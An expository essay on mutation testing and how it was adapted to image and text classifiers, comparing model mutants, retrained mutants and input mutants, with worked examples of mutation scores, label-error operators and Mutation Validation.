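# Mutation-based testing of image and text classifiers

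## What mutation testing is and how it came to classifiers

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tester makes many copies of a working program, puts one small deliberate mistake into each, and runs the tests on all of them. If most of the copies fail at least one test, the tests are probably good. Programmers have had the method since the 1970s. In 2018 researchers adapted it to neural-network classifiers, which sort things into categories, such as photographs into "cat" or "dog" and film reviews into "favorable" or "unfavorable".

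By then other researchers were testing classifiers differently, by brightening a photograph or misspelling a word and checking whether the answer changed. People now often call this mutation testing too, though it evaluates the classifier rather than the tests. A high percentage can therefore be good or bad. Tests that detect 80% of the planted mistakes are fairly good, but a classifier that changes its answer for 80% of slightly brightened photographs is very unreliable.

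### Ordinary programs

Here is a program that adds a shipping charge to a price:

```
def total(price, shipping):
    result = price + shipping
    return result
```

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of small, deliberate change to a program. One common operator replaces a plus with a minus, for example changing `result = price + shipping` to `result = price - shipping`. The changed program is called a mutant.

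A test kills a mutant when the mutant's result differs from the original program's. With a price of 10 and shipping of 0, both programs return 10, because subtracting zero is the same as adding it, so the mutant survives. With a price of 10 and shipping of 5, the original returns 15 and the mutant returns 5, so this test kills the mutant.

Suppose other operators produce three more mutants, which compute `price * shipping`, plain `price`, and `shipping + price`. The zero-shipping test kills only the multiplication, which returns 0. The test with 10 and 5 kills the subtraction, the multiplication and plain `price`. No test can kill `shipping + price`, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. Software engineers call a mutant that always behaves like the original program an equivalent mutant.

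DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, defined the mutation score of a test set $T$ for a program $P$ as

$$ms(P,T) = \frac{|DM(P,T)|}{|M(P)| - |EM(P)|}$$

where $M(P)$ is the set of mutants, $EM(P)$ the equivalent ones among them, and $DM(P,T)$ the ones that $T$ kills. The zero-shipping test alone scores 1/(4 − 1), or 33%. Both tests together score 3/3, or 100%. If the tester forgets to take out the equivalent mutant, the same two tests score 75%, and no extra test can improve on that.

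The standard mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants, but not every paper uses that denominator, so it is worth checking. *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (Ghanbari and Tavakkol, 2025) describes the traditional score as killed mutants divided by surviving ones, which would give the two tests above a score of 300%.

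### Two assumptions and a nuisance

Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* traces the method to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. The survey collects more than 390 publications on the method from 1977 to 2009. Testers can't plant every possible bug, so they plant small ones and hope that tests which catch those will also catch real ones. In 1978 DeMillo, Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed two assumptions that would justify this hope.

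The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so real bugs lie a few small edits away from a correct program. According to Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, a program that passes good enough tests is either correct or "pathological". Mutation testing offers no protection against pathological programs, which they describe as those whose author was incompetent or didn't understand the task.

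The coupling effect is the assumption that tests which catch all the small faults also catch the large ones. It is easier to check by experiment, and early results supported it. DeMillo reported a trial on six Cobol programs of 100 to 700 lines. The experimenters first built tests that killed every killable single-change mutant, then ran those tests on 50,000 mutants of each program, each with two random changes. Of the 300,000 double mutants, 128 survived, but 121 of those were equivalent to the original program, so the tests missed only seven. When the two changes were correlated, the tests missed 23 of 60,000 mutants, 19 of them from a single program. Jia and Harman describe later experiments by Jeff Offutt in which tests built for single changes killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes.

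I think that is good evidence about double and triple changes, but much weaker evidence about mistakes a programmer makes after misreading the specification, since no pair of swapped operators resembles such mistakes.

Equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, are a problem for mutation testing. Budd and colleagues showed why no algorithm can eliminate them all. If an algorithm could generate, for any program, test data that distinguishes it from every mutant that behaves differently, then comparing the program and a mutant on that data would show whether they are equivalent. But program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every pair of programs, so no such algorithm can exist.

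*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of all mutants are equivalent. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual figure for rule-based tools at 10% to 15%. Meta instead had a language model write mutants that imitated privacy bugs, and 25% of them were trivially equivalent. Identifying equivalent mutants is an undecidable problem, but language models have made it easier in practice. Meta's language-model judge found 47% of the equivalent mutants and was right 79% of the time when it called a mutant equivalent. Simple preprocessing raised those figures to 96% and 95%. Shu and colleagues also found that language models beat ten older detection methods on Java and C programs.

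### What a classifier consists of

A classifier learns from examples how to tell a 3 from an 8, and nobody writes down the rule. A developer creates the training data by collecting examples and attaching the right answer, called the label, to each. A training program then adjusts a long list of numbers, the weights, until the network's answers on the training data mostly match the labels. The finished classifier predicts a label for a new image or text.

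The developer checks how well the classifier works by running it on a test set of labeled examples that it did not train on. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. One small network in the experiments below has 107,786 adjustable numbers and gets 97.0% of the test images right.

Every possible image can be pictured as a point in a very large space. A decision boundary is the surface in that space where the predicted label switches, for example from 3 to 8. A tester can change the prediction for an image near the boundary by changing the model, which moves the boundary, or by changing the image, which moves the point. Classical mutation testing corresponds to moving the boundary because it alters the program.

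### MuNN and DeepMutation

*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) describes how two groups adapted mutation testing to neural networks in parallel in 2018. Shen and colleagues made the simpler proposal, MuNN, which treats a trained network as the program and edits it directly. A network is made of neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists MuNN's five operators: deleting an input neuron, deleting hidden neurons, changing activation functions, changing biases, and changing weights.

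Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, introduced changes earlier, before training. They reasoned that bugs enter through the training data and the training program, because these determine a classifier's behavior. Their tool slightly changes the data or the program and trains again. The resulting classifier, called a model mutant, is then run on the same test set as the original.

DeepMutation has five data operators, each modeled on something that goes wrong when people collect data. Data repetition duplicates some examples, as happens when sources overlap. Label error gives some examples a wrong label. Data missing removes some examples, as somebody might by accident. Data shuffle changes the order of the training examples, which often matters in practice even though it shouldn't in theory. Noise perturbation adds random noise to examples, for instance to some pixels of an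 image, much as rain or dust might.

All five operators change the training data and leave the test images unchanged. DeepMutation's noise operator, for example, adds noise to some of the training images, and the resulting classifier is then tested on clean images.

Three more operators change the training program by adding or removing a layer of neurons or removing activation functions. Since training can take hours, Ma and colleagues also supplied eight operators that edit a trained model without retraining it, as MuNN does. Skipping retraining let them make more model mutants in their experiment. They made 50 for each operator that edits weights or neurons, compared with 20 for each data operator, with changes to 1% of the training data.

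As in classical mutation testing, Ma and colleagues removed tests that the original model gets wrong before running the model mutants. They also discarded any model mutant with an error rate above 20%, to keep the mutants close to the original. They changed the score to count killed classes instead of killed mutants, because a large test set nearly always contains at least one image that a given model mutant gets wrong, and almost every test set would have received an excellent classical score.

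Ma and colleagues tested whether better test sets get higher mutation scores. They drew pairs of samples of equal size, one spread evenly over the ten classes and one with about 80% of its images from a single class. The even sample scored higher in every comparison, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like airplanes and cats. That is the right result, but the test was easy, because a test set made up mostly of one class, such as sevens, is clearly poor even without creating 50 mutant models.

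The two classical assumptions transferred less easily to deep learning. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems* (2019), tests that expose artificial faults must also expose real ones for the transfer to work. Ma and colleagues had said that their operators were not meant to simulate human mistakes. Panichella and Liem point out that the "programmer" that sets the weights is an optimization routine, so it is hard to say what would make it competent. They also dispute whether changing the training data counts as mutation testing. *Exploring the Fundamentals of Mutations in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds that researchers select model mutants by accuracy and error rate and neglect the size of the underlying change, which leaves "small fault" without a clear meaning.

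Equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original, also occur in classifiers. *TensorMutation* (2026), which uses a neural network to predict how a mutation will alter the weights, has to allow for requests that change nothing because they give a layer the activation function it already has. Subtler cases are worse, because a mutant can have different weights and still give every image tried so far the same label as the original.

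Later tools mostly built on DeepMutation. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) describes three of them: DeepMutation++ extended the method to recurrent networks, which read their input in sequence; DeepCrime based its operators on evidence of real faults; and DeepMetis generates new test inputs to raise the mutation score. DeepCrime partly closes the gap between planted and real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) lists 24 of its operators, which cover the training data, the loss function and the learning settings, among other things. DeepMutation's 2018 operators are still in use. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) generates its model mutants with DeepMutation's engine, at the default setting of 1% of neurons.

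### Changing the input instead

The practice of altering test inputs comes from a different technique, metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998. It tests programs whose correct output nobody knows. Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits. A tester can't say offhand what the sine of 1.234 should be, but does know that sin(π − x) = sin x. So the tester runs the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234, and if the answers differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug.

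The same technique works on classifiers. The tester makes an input mutant, a changed copy of one test input, and runs the unchanged model on it. A slightly darker photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so the predicted label should not change. A film review that calls the plot "terrible" is still negative if the word is misspelled "terible". In 2017, Yuchi Tian and colleagues applied this technique to driving software in DeepTest. They brightened, blurred and rotated road images and added fog and rain, then checked that the steering angle stayed about the same.

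Corruption benchmarks standardized the practice by providing fixed collections of damaged test images, so that every classifier is tested on the same damage. ImageNet-C, released in 2019, contains ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and changes in brightness, each at five levels of severity.

Researchers almost immediately began using the name "mutation testing" for input changes too. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each image and counted how often the label changed. They used the count to judge whether that image was adversarial, meaning doctored by an attacker to fool the classifier, rather than to grade a test set or a classifier. On MNIST, with the smallest alterations, ordinary images changed label 0.13% of the time and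 images from one common attack 4.86% of the time.

*DeepMutation++* (2019) generates mutants of a model for use in robustness analysis, which people had mostly done by changing the inputs. Tools that test a network on large numbers of altered images also call their image operations mutations.

A study can use both methods and keep them separate. *Improving Testing of Deep-Learning Systems* altered MNIST images by changing the light or covering parts of them, and added the results to a test set of 1,000 images. The altered images served as tests, while the mutants were all models, made with DeepMutation's operators. After the images were added, the average mutation scores of three models rose from 0.60, 0.58 and 0.59 to 0.67, 0.64 and 0.64. I'm not sure how much this improvement means, because extra tests can never lower a mutation score when the mutants are held fixed. The right comparison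 was with adding the same number of ordinary digits.

Current usage mostly combines the two lists, so label errors and missing data appear alongside blur and brightness as if they were the same kind of mutation. Some names belong to both lists. "Noise" can mean noise in the training images, which produces a model mutant, or noise in a test image, which produces an input mutant. "Missing data" can mean deleted training examples or a word dropped from the review being classified, and "shuffle" can mean reordering the training examples or the words of a sentence.

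## What is being tested when data, model or input is changed

A classifier's prediction depends on the input and on the model's weights. The weights depend on the training data, the training program and the random choices that the program makes as it runs, such as the weights it starts from. In symbols,

$$\text{prediction} = f(x, w), \qquad w = \text{Train}(D, P, r)$$

where $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights, $D$ the training data, $P$ the training program and $r$ the random choices. A tester can change $D$ and train again, change $w$ directly, or change $x$.

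### Three places to make a change

Suppose a tester mislabels 1% of MNIST's training digits, trains again, and finds that the new model classifies a certain 3 as an 8. The test image and the training program are the same as before. The wrong labels may have moved the decision boundary past this image, but different random choices during training may also have changed the prediction. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) point out in *DeepCrime* that a network trained twice on the same data can classify the same input differently, so one changed prediction is weak evidence that the labels had an effect. Their tool trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two sets of accuracies.

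Ma and colleagues instead tried to remove the randomness by fixing every random seed and training on a single processor thread, because training on a graphics card stayed unpredictable even with fixed seeds. This makes the experiment repeatable, but another seed might have produced a different list of changed predictions. Even with randomness controlled, the tester has changed 600 labels at once and can't tell which of those changes affected the predictions.

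Editing the trained model avoids this problem. The tester copies the finished weights, alters some of them and runs the same test images, so if a prediction changes, the edit caused it. The result can still depend heavily on which weights the tool picks. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) made two mutants of the same MNIST model with an operator that inverts the activation of some neurons, and the mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. They also made 20 mutants of one model with each operator and measured the share of training images that some of the 20 classified correctly and others did not. The share was 99.97% for the inverting operator, 0.28% for one that adds mild noise to the weights, and exactly zero for one that removes a layer. The layer-removing operator could only remove dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training and do nothing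 afterwards, so its mutants were all equivalent to the original.

When the tester changes a test input, the weights stay the same and the model runs on the changed copy. An ordinary trained network normally gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, so a changed label shows that the model treats the two versions differently, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong. For example, closing the open left side of a 3 turns it into an 8, so the label should change.

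Changing the data, the model or the input takes very different amounts of computing time. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where producing and analyzing DeepCrime's mutants of one small MNIST network took more than 123 hours. Kim and colleagues' tool, which edits trained models, produces mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime does. An input mutant requires one extra prediction. Testers may therefore want to skip the retraining that DeepCrime requires and apply the label errors, deletions and shuffling to the test set of a finished model.

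### What a fixed model cannot show

That shortcut can't work, because $f(x, w)$ does not include the label of the test image or the other images in the test set. Suppose a model gets 970 of 1,000 test images right, an accuracy of 97.0%.

If the tester gives wrong labels to 10 images that the model had right, all 1,000 predictions stay the same, but the reported accuracy falls from 97.0% to 96.0%. The drop comes from the wrong labels, since the model has not changed. If the tester deletes 10 images that the model had wrong, the other 990 predictions stay the same and the accuracy rises to 970/990, or 98.0%. Reordering the test set changes neither the predictions nor the accuracy.

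The prediction-change rate for all three operations is therefore zero, and a program that reports any other value probably has a bug. The most likely bug is comparing the wrong rows. Suppose a program lists an accurate model's predictions before and after shuffling a test set with ten equally common classes, then compares the two lists row by row. About 90% of the rows will differ, because each row now compares predictions for two randomly paired images. The program has to match predictions by image identifier instead.

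Exceptions arise when the calculation uses something besides the input and the weights. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales a neuron's value by the average and spread of that neuron's values over a group of images. During training, the group is the batch, meaning the images that the network processes together. At prediction time, the software normally uses averages stored during training, and then everything above holds. But if a tester forgets to switch the network out of training mode, or recomputes the averages on purpose so that the model adapts to new conditions, each prediction depends on the other images in its batch.

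For example, suppose a neuron has the value 4 for a certain image. If the batch's three values are 0, 2 and 4, normalization turns the 4 into about +1.22. If they are 4, 6 and 8, it turns the same 4 into about −1.22, and a common activation function then sets it to zero. So reordering or deleting test images can change a prediction here, but changing a test label can't.

Language models are another exception. A user can ask one to classify a film review and include a few labeled reviews in the prompt as examples. Those examples are part of the input $x$, so changing one of their labels, or their order, can change the prediction for the review being classified while the weights stay the same. The tester has then made an input mutant, even if the operator is called "label error".

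Quantum neural networks run on quantum circuits, whose measurements are inherently random. *QuanForge* (Shao, Xia and Zhao, 2026) combines 1,000 measurements into each prediction, but repeated predictions for the same input can still differ.

### One ratio, two readings

Suppose a tester makes 100 mutants of a model and the test set kills 70 of them. If another test set kills only 40 of the same mutants, the first test set is better at detecting changes. But suppose the tester keeps the first test set and makes 100 mutants of another model in the same way, and only 40 of those die. Then the first model is more fragile, because the same small edits spoil it more often. So what is being tested depends on whether the comparison is between test sets or between models, and not only on whether the mutants are models or inputs.

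Shao and colleagues hold the test set fixed and use their kill rate to measure how fragile a model is. They add in a footnote that the kill rate can instead grade test sets if the mutants are held fixed.

To see whether mutation scores can grade test sets, they took 100 random test images per class and built several easier and harder variants. They then compared the scores on 12 combinations of network and task. The easier sets, such as one containing only images that the model classified with high confidence, scored lower than the random set in all 36 comparisons. The harder sets, which included noisy and brightness-adjusted images, scored higher in 45 of 48. (Shao and colleagues describe the harder sets as scoring higher throughout, but their own results contain three exceptions.)

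They then kept the test images fixed and changed different parts of the networks. When they replaced operations in the first half of one network's circuit, the tests could kill 86% of the mutants, against 70% for the second half. The higher rate is worrying here because it means the first half tolerates changes less well. In another of their networks the second half was more sensitive, so the result is not a general rule about where networks are fragile.

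A single ratio with nothing to compare it to combines the effects of test quality, model fragility and the size of the changes. Damaging a model severely enough can push the kill rate near 100% even if the tests are weak. The same problem applies to input mutants. If a model changes its answer for more of one collection of altered photographs than of another, the alterations in the first may have been harsher.

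The ratio can also measure the quality of something other than tests or models. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* makes changes that threaten a research project's reproducibility and tests whether the project's own validation checks detect them. A high kill rate then suggests that the checks are effective.

Most work in the DeepMutation line uses the ratio to grade tests. *DeepMetis* (2021) generates inputs to raise this grade, and adding them to test sets increased the sets' ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. Some increase was expected because the tool built the inputs to detect those mutants, but the enlarged test sets also exposed mutants that the tool had not used to generate inputs.

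### DeepMutation's experiment

Ma and colleagues also meant to grade tests when they compared test sets drawn evenly across classes with sets drawn mostly from one class. They used three models. A and B classify MNIST digits, with test accuracies of 97.0% and 98.7%. C classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with a test accuracy of 78.3%. For each model, they drew five pairs of samples from the training data, with 5,000 images per sample, and five pairs from the test data, with 1,000 images per sample. This gave 30 pairs, each with one even sample and one drawn mostly from one class.

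A mutant's error rate is the share of images it gets wrong among those the original model gets right. The table gives the average over all mutants, in percent. Some of the retrained mutants have 1% of the training data changed and others have a changed training program, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of changing data.

| Model | Sample | Retrained, even | Retrained, mostly one class | Edited, even | Edited, mostly one class |
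|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 training images | 2.43 | 0.13 | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| A | 1,000 test images | 0.23 | 0.17 | 4.38 | 4.06 |
| B | 5,000 training images | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1.67 | 1.56 |
| B | 1,000 test images | 0.66 | 0.21 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| C | 5,000 training images | 3.84 | 2.99 | 9.11 | 7.34 |
| C | 1,000 test images | 17.20 | 13.44 | 11.48 | 9.00 |

The even sample has the higher error rate in all 12 comparisons, as it should if the error rate reflects how good the tests are. Some of the gaps are tiny, though. For the edited mutants of model B, the difference on test images is 0.08 percentage points.

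The differences between models are much larger than the differences between samples, and harder to interpret as differences in test quality. With evenly drawn test images, the retrained mutants of B get 0.66% wrong and those of C get 17.20% wrong, but this doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 test images are 26 times better than the MNIST ones. Model C gets 97.1% of its training images right but only 78.3% of its test images, so it has fitted its training data closely and is less reliable on other images. Many of the test images it gets right are probably near a decision boundary, so a slightly different model misclassifies them. The average across all mutants may have been higher than 17.20%, since Ma and colleagues discarded every mutant with an error rate above 20%.

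C's 1,000 test images kill more than its 5,000 training images, mostly because of a property of model C. Ma and colleagues nevertheless read the gap as a difference in test quality and conclude that a larger test set isn't always a better one. The test images are better tests in the narrow sense that they kill more.

The same problem affects their advice on improving a test set. They used edited mutants to grade the test images of each class separately. For model A, the 3s scored lowest, at 6.25 out of 10, and the 8s highest, at 9.72. They concluded that the test images of 3s could be improved. That may be true, but the low score could also be a good sign, because model A may recognize 3s securely. The scores don't show which explanation is right, since the 3s and the 8s test different parts of the model. A developer could find out by collecting more unusual 3s and checking whether the original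 model gets them wrong.

### Does changing the training data count as mutation testing?

Panichella and Liem deny that it does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In mutation testing, the tester changes the program and leaves the tests alone.
2. Training a model resembles test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes enough of them. The training algorithm is the programmer, the model is the program, and each labeled example is a test with its expected answer.
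3. So the training data is a test suite.
4. Operators such as label error change the training data.
5. So these operators change the tests, not the program.

They call this test amplification, which means altering or extending existing tests. They say only edits to a trained model clearly qualify as mutation testing. Changes to the training program are ambiguous, because that code could be the program itself or only a specification for the real program, the trained model.

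The analogy in the second step is good, but the last step goes too far. Changing the training data does change a test suite, and retraining then produces a new program, which the tester runs on the unchanged test set. Panichella and Liem themselves count the test set as another test suite, separate from the training data. If the goal is to grade the training data, they are right that DeepMutation changes what it is supposed to grade. But Ma and colleagues want to grade the test set, and for that purpose they do change the program, indirectly through the training data, and leave the tests alone.

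When we change the program indirectly, by retraining it, nobody knows how large the change will be. Retraining can alter every weight in the network even if the data hasn't changed, so Panichella and Liem have good reason to ask what a "small" mutant would be.

They also object that the mutants are unrealistic. The data operators imitate mechanical problems such as noisy measurements, but the more serious mistakes in collecting data, such as bias, may not be visible in any single example. Edited models are also unrealistic, because no training software would suddenly duplicate a layer between two rounds of training. So the edits that best fit the definition of mutation testing are poor imitations of real faults.

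In their original paper, Ma and colleagues answered the complaint that mutants are unrealistic by explaining that they wanted to grade test data, not to imitate human faults. Ahmed and colleagues likewise distinguish mutants that serve as targets for tests, which should be hard to kill, from mutants that stand in for real faults, which should be realistic. This is a fair answer if unrealistic mutants can be used to separate good test sets from bad ones.

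Humbatova and colleagues compared each classifier's full test set with a weak set, which kept only the inputs that the model classified with complete confidence. Useful mutants should give the weak set a much lower mutation score. DeepCrime, which retrains models, separated the two sets far better than DeepMutation++, which edits trained models. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) restates this finding to explain why it uses DeepCrime to plant faults.

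Later work by Kim and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind DeepCrime, suggests that those particular edits caused the problem. On MNIST, when DeepMutation++ shuffled weights or swapped neurons, the weak test set lost less than 0.3% of the full set's score. Kim and colleagues suspected that these edits changed the model so drastically that any test set would detect them. Their own tool slightly shrinks some of the weights and searches for the smallest change that the training data can still detect. Its mutants were better at separating weak test sets from full ones. On average over four models, the share of its score that a test set lost when weakened was 60 percentage points higher than with DeepMutation++ and 25 points higher than with DeepCrime.

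This supports Ma and colleagues' position. Shrinking random weights imitates no known human mistake, but it measures the quality of test sets better than faults modeled on real ones do. However, the result covers only one kind of bad test set. For classifiers, the weak sets lack images near the decision boundary. Very mild edits affect mainly those images, so they unsurprisingly reveal when such images are missing. We don't know whether they would also reveal that a test set has no dark photographs.

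Mutants made by retraining represent real faults better than mutants made by changing a trained model directly. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* compared DeepCrime's and DeepMutation++'s mutants with 86 real faults by measuring how often the inputs that kill a mutant also expose the real fault. Retrained mutants had the highest median, or tied for it, in 56 of the 86 cases. They also led in 15 of the 19 cases where the real fault was in the training data, although every kind of mutant matched these faults less closely. Those 19 faults were problems such as missing values and duplicates in tabular data, so they are indirect evidence about images and text. Only five of DeepCrime's 24 operators change the training data, so its realism may come mostly from the others.

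## Label errors and missing examples in training data

The label-error and missing-data operators damage the training data before the tester retrains the model. A description like "1% label errors" omits most of the factors that determine how much harm the operator does.

### Changing labels

Ma and colleagues describe two versions of an operator that changes training labels. The global version picks examples from the whole training set, and the local version picks them from one type of data, such as the sevens in MNIST. Changing 1% of the labels in MNIST's 60,000 training digits affects 600 digits. If the local version changes that many sevens, it mislabels almost a tenth of the 6,265 in the training set and no other digits. Ma and colleagues don't say how their tool chooses the new label.

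DeepCrime, a mutation testing tool by Humbatova and colleagues, introduces label errors into a single class. The user sets a percentage, and the tool replaces that percentage of the class's labels with other labels picked at random. If the user names no class, the tool uses the most common one, which in MNIST is the digit 1. With this default, a setting of 10% changes about 674 MNIST labels, compared with 6,000 if it applied to all classes.

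The rule for picking the new label also matters. If the operator changes a share $\eta$ of the labels and picks at random among the wrong ones, each of the $k-1$ wrong labels receives a share $\eta/(k-1)$. If it always uses the next label in the list, one wrong label receives all of $\eta$. With ten digits and $\eta$ = 20%, 800 of every 1,000 sevens keep their label under either rule. Random picking spreads the other 200 over nine digits, about 22 each, while the next-label rule turns them all into eights. A network learns a consistent mistake much more easily than a scattered one. "7" remains the most common label for sevens until the operator has changed 90% of them with random picking, but only until it has changed 50% with the next-label rule.

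A common mistake when injecting label errors is to pick the new label at random from all the classes, including the correct one. This leaves about a tenth of the selected labels unchanged on MNIST, which has ten classes, and about half unchanged on film reviews with two classes.

DeepCrime also has an overlap operator, which copies examples from the largest class and gives the copies the label of the second-largest. In MNIST these classes are the ones and the sevens, so each copied image appears in the training data as both a 1 and a 7, and no classifier can match both labels.

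### Removing examples

Ma and colleagues delete examples from the whole training set or from one type of data. DeepCrime's version deletes the same percentage from every class, so the class proportions don't change.

DeepCrime has a separate unbalancing operator to change the class proportions. It deletes a percentage of the examples in classes that are smaller than average. In MNIST the average class size is 6,000, and seven of the ten digits fall below it because ones, threes and sevens are more common. Unbalancing MNIST by 50% therefore deletes half the examples in the seven smaller classes, about 20,400 images, which may not be what the tester intended. If all classes are the same size, as in CIFAR-10, the operator deletes nothing and every mutant is equivalent to the original.

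A tester can also delete a whole class from the training data. A digit classifier trained without sevens misclassifies every seven, which lowers its accuracy on MNIST by about ten percentage points, since 1,028 of the 10,000 test images are sevens. DeepMutation's cutoff is a 20% error rate, so it would keep this mutant. If the tester deletes all the unfavorable film reviews from a sentiment classifier's training data, the classifier labels every review favorable. It gets half the reviews wrong on an evenly split test set, so DeepMutation would discard it.

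### Finding weak test sets

DeepCrime looks for the mildest damage detectable with a set of examples. It tries the most severe setting first, then repeatedly halves the range. At each setting, it counts the mutant as killed if the mutant's accuracy over the 20 retrainings differs from the original's by a margin that is both large enough and unlikely to be due to chance.

Testing on MNIST's training images could detect wrong labels in about 3% of the images of the digit 1, or roughly 210 wrong labels among 60,000 images. It could also detect the deletion of about 3% of all the images. The search tried no smaller amounts, so the real limits may be lower. Unbalancing the training data became detectable at about 9%.

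The mutation score is the share of this detectable range that the test set also detects. Humbatova and colleagues give the example of training data that detects any deletion above 5%, and a test set that needs at least 25%. The search goes up to 99%, so the score is

$$\frac{0.99 - 0.25}{0.99 - 0.05} = 0.79$$

A score of 79% means that a developer could lose almost a quarter of the training data without the test set revealing the loss.

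The weak test sets described earlier, which keep only the inputs that the model classifies with complete confidence, score much lower than the full sets. For MNIST, the weak set contained 4,813 of the 10,000 test images and scored 12%, compared with 100% for the full set. For a classifier that recognizes speakers from recordings, the weak set scored 47% and the full set 85%. These scores are averages over many operators, not only the ones that change labels or delete examples.

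### Label errors usually do more harm than missing examples

In *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of several kinds of damage to image data. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines the copies. They spread each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), over 100 simulated devices and damaged the data on half of the devices. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

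| Damage on half of the devices | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | −39.0 | −21.3 |
| 75% of images deleted | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| Largest two classes overlapped by 75% | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Smaller classes reduced by 75% | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Deleting 75% of the images on half the devices removes 37.5% of all the training data, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 4.3 points. Assigning random labels on the same devices lowered accuracy nine times as much, because the model learns false associations from mislabeled images instead of just having fewer images to learn from.

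The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the random labels were meant as an attack and were much more severe than an ordinary 1% error. Averaging separately trained models also differs from training one model on all the data. The unbalancing figure probably means little, since the classes were already equal in size and the operator may have had almost nothing to delete. Overlap did noticeable damage in a third data set, which contains brain scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. That makes sense, because the data set has only two classes, so confusing the largest two affects every class.

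The total can hide heavy damage to what a classifier learns about rare features, which is easiest to see in text. Suppose a simple film-review classifier counts how often each word occurs in favorable and unfavorable reviews. "Excellent" occurs in 400 reviews, 380 of them favorable. If the operator flips 10% of all labels, the expected count becomes 344 favorable and 56 unfavorable, so the word still indicates a favorable review. "Turgid" occurs in four reviews, all unfavorable. The operator has about a 5% chance of flipping at least two of those four labels, in which case the word no longer indicates an unfavorable review.

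If a word appears in only four reviews, randomly deleting 10% of the reviews has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of removing all four. But if one critic wrote all four, losing that critic's reviews removes the word from the training data. Random deletion therefore simulates the loss of a source poorly. To find out which classes or topics depend on few examples, a tester has to delete one group of examples at a time, retrain, and measure accuracy for each group separately.

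### Mutation Validation

Label errors can also show whether a model overfits, meaning that it memorizes its training examples, accidents included, instead of learning the pattern behind them. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2023), in *Model Validation Using Mutated Training Labels*, call their method Mutation Validation. It needs no test set, and it grades the learning method instead of the tests:

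1. Train a model on the original data and measure its accuracy on the same data. Call this $A$.
2. In each class, pick 20% of the labels at random and change each one to the next label in the list. The last label becomes the first.
3. Train a new model on the changed labels, using the same method and settings.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the training examples twice, once against the original labels ($B$) and once against the changed labels ($C$).
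5. Calculate the score, where $\eta$ is the share of labels changed:

$$m = (1 - 2\eta)B + A - C + \eta$$

The term $A - C$ is the fall in training accuracy. A fall is a good sign here because a model that has learned the real pattern keeps predicting the original labels for the examples whose labels changed. For such a model, $A$ and $B$ are both 100% and $C$ is 80%, so the score is 0.6 + 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The training accuracy of a model that memorizes everything doesn't fall. It has $A$ = 100%, $B$ = 80% and $C$ = 100%, so it scores 0.48 + 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.68. A model that guesses between two classes has 50% for all three and scores 0.5.

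Most models lie between these cases. If a model fits the original labels perfectly and memorizes a share $q$ of the changed ones, then $B = 1 - \eta q$ and $C = 1 - \eta + \eta q$, and the formula simplifies to

$$m = 1 - 2\eta(1-\eta)q$$

With $\eta$ = 20%, memorizing another tenth of the wrong labels lowers the score by about 0.03. A memorizing model's score also depends on $\eta$, so scores are comparable only if the tester changes the same share of labels each time.

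Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 18 data sets. Six were artificial, with points arranged in simple shapes so that people could see which classifiers drew a sensible boundary. They ranked seven kinds of classifier by Mutation Validation, by test accuracy and by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data and tests on that part. They then took the top two from each ranking. Of those picked using Mutation Validation, 92% were suitable, compared with 53% for cross-validation and 55% for test accuracy.

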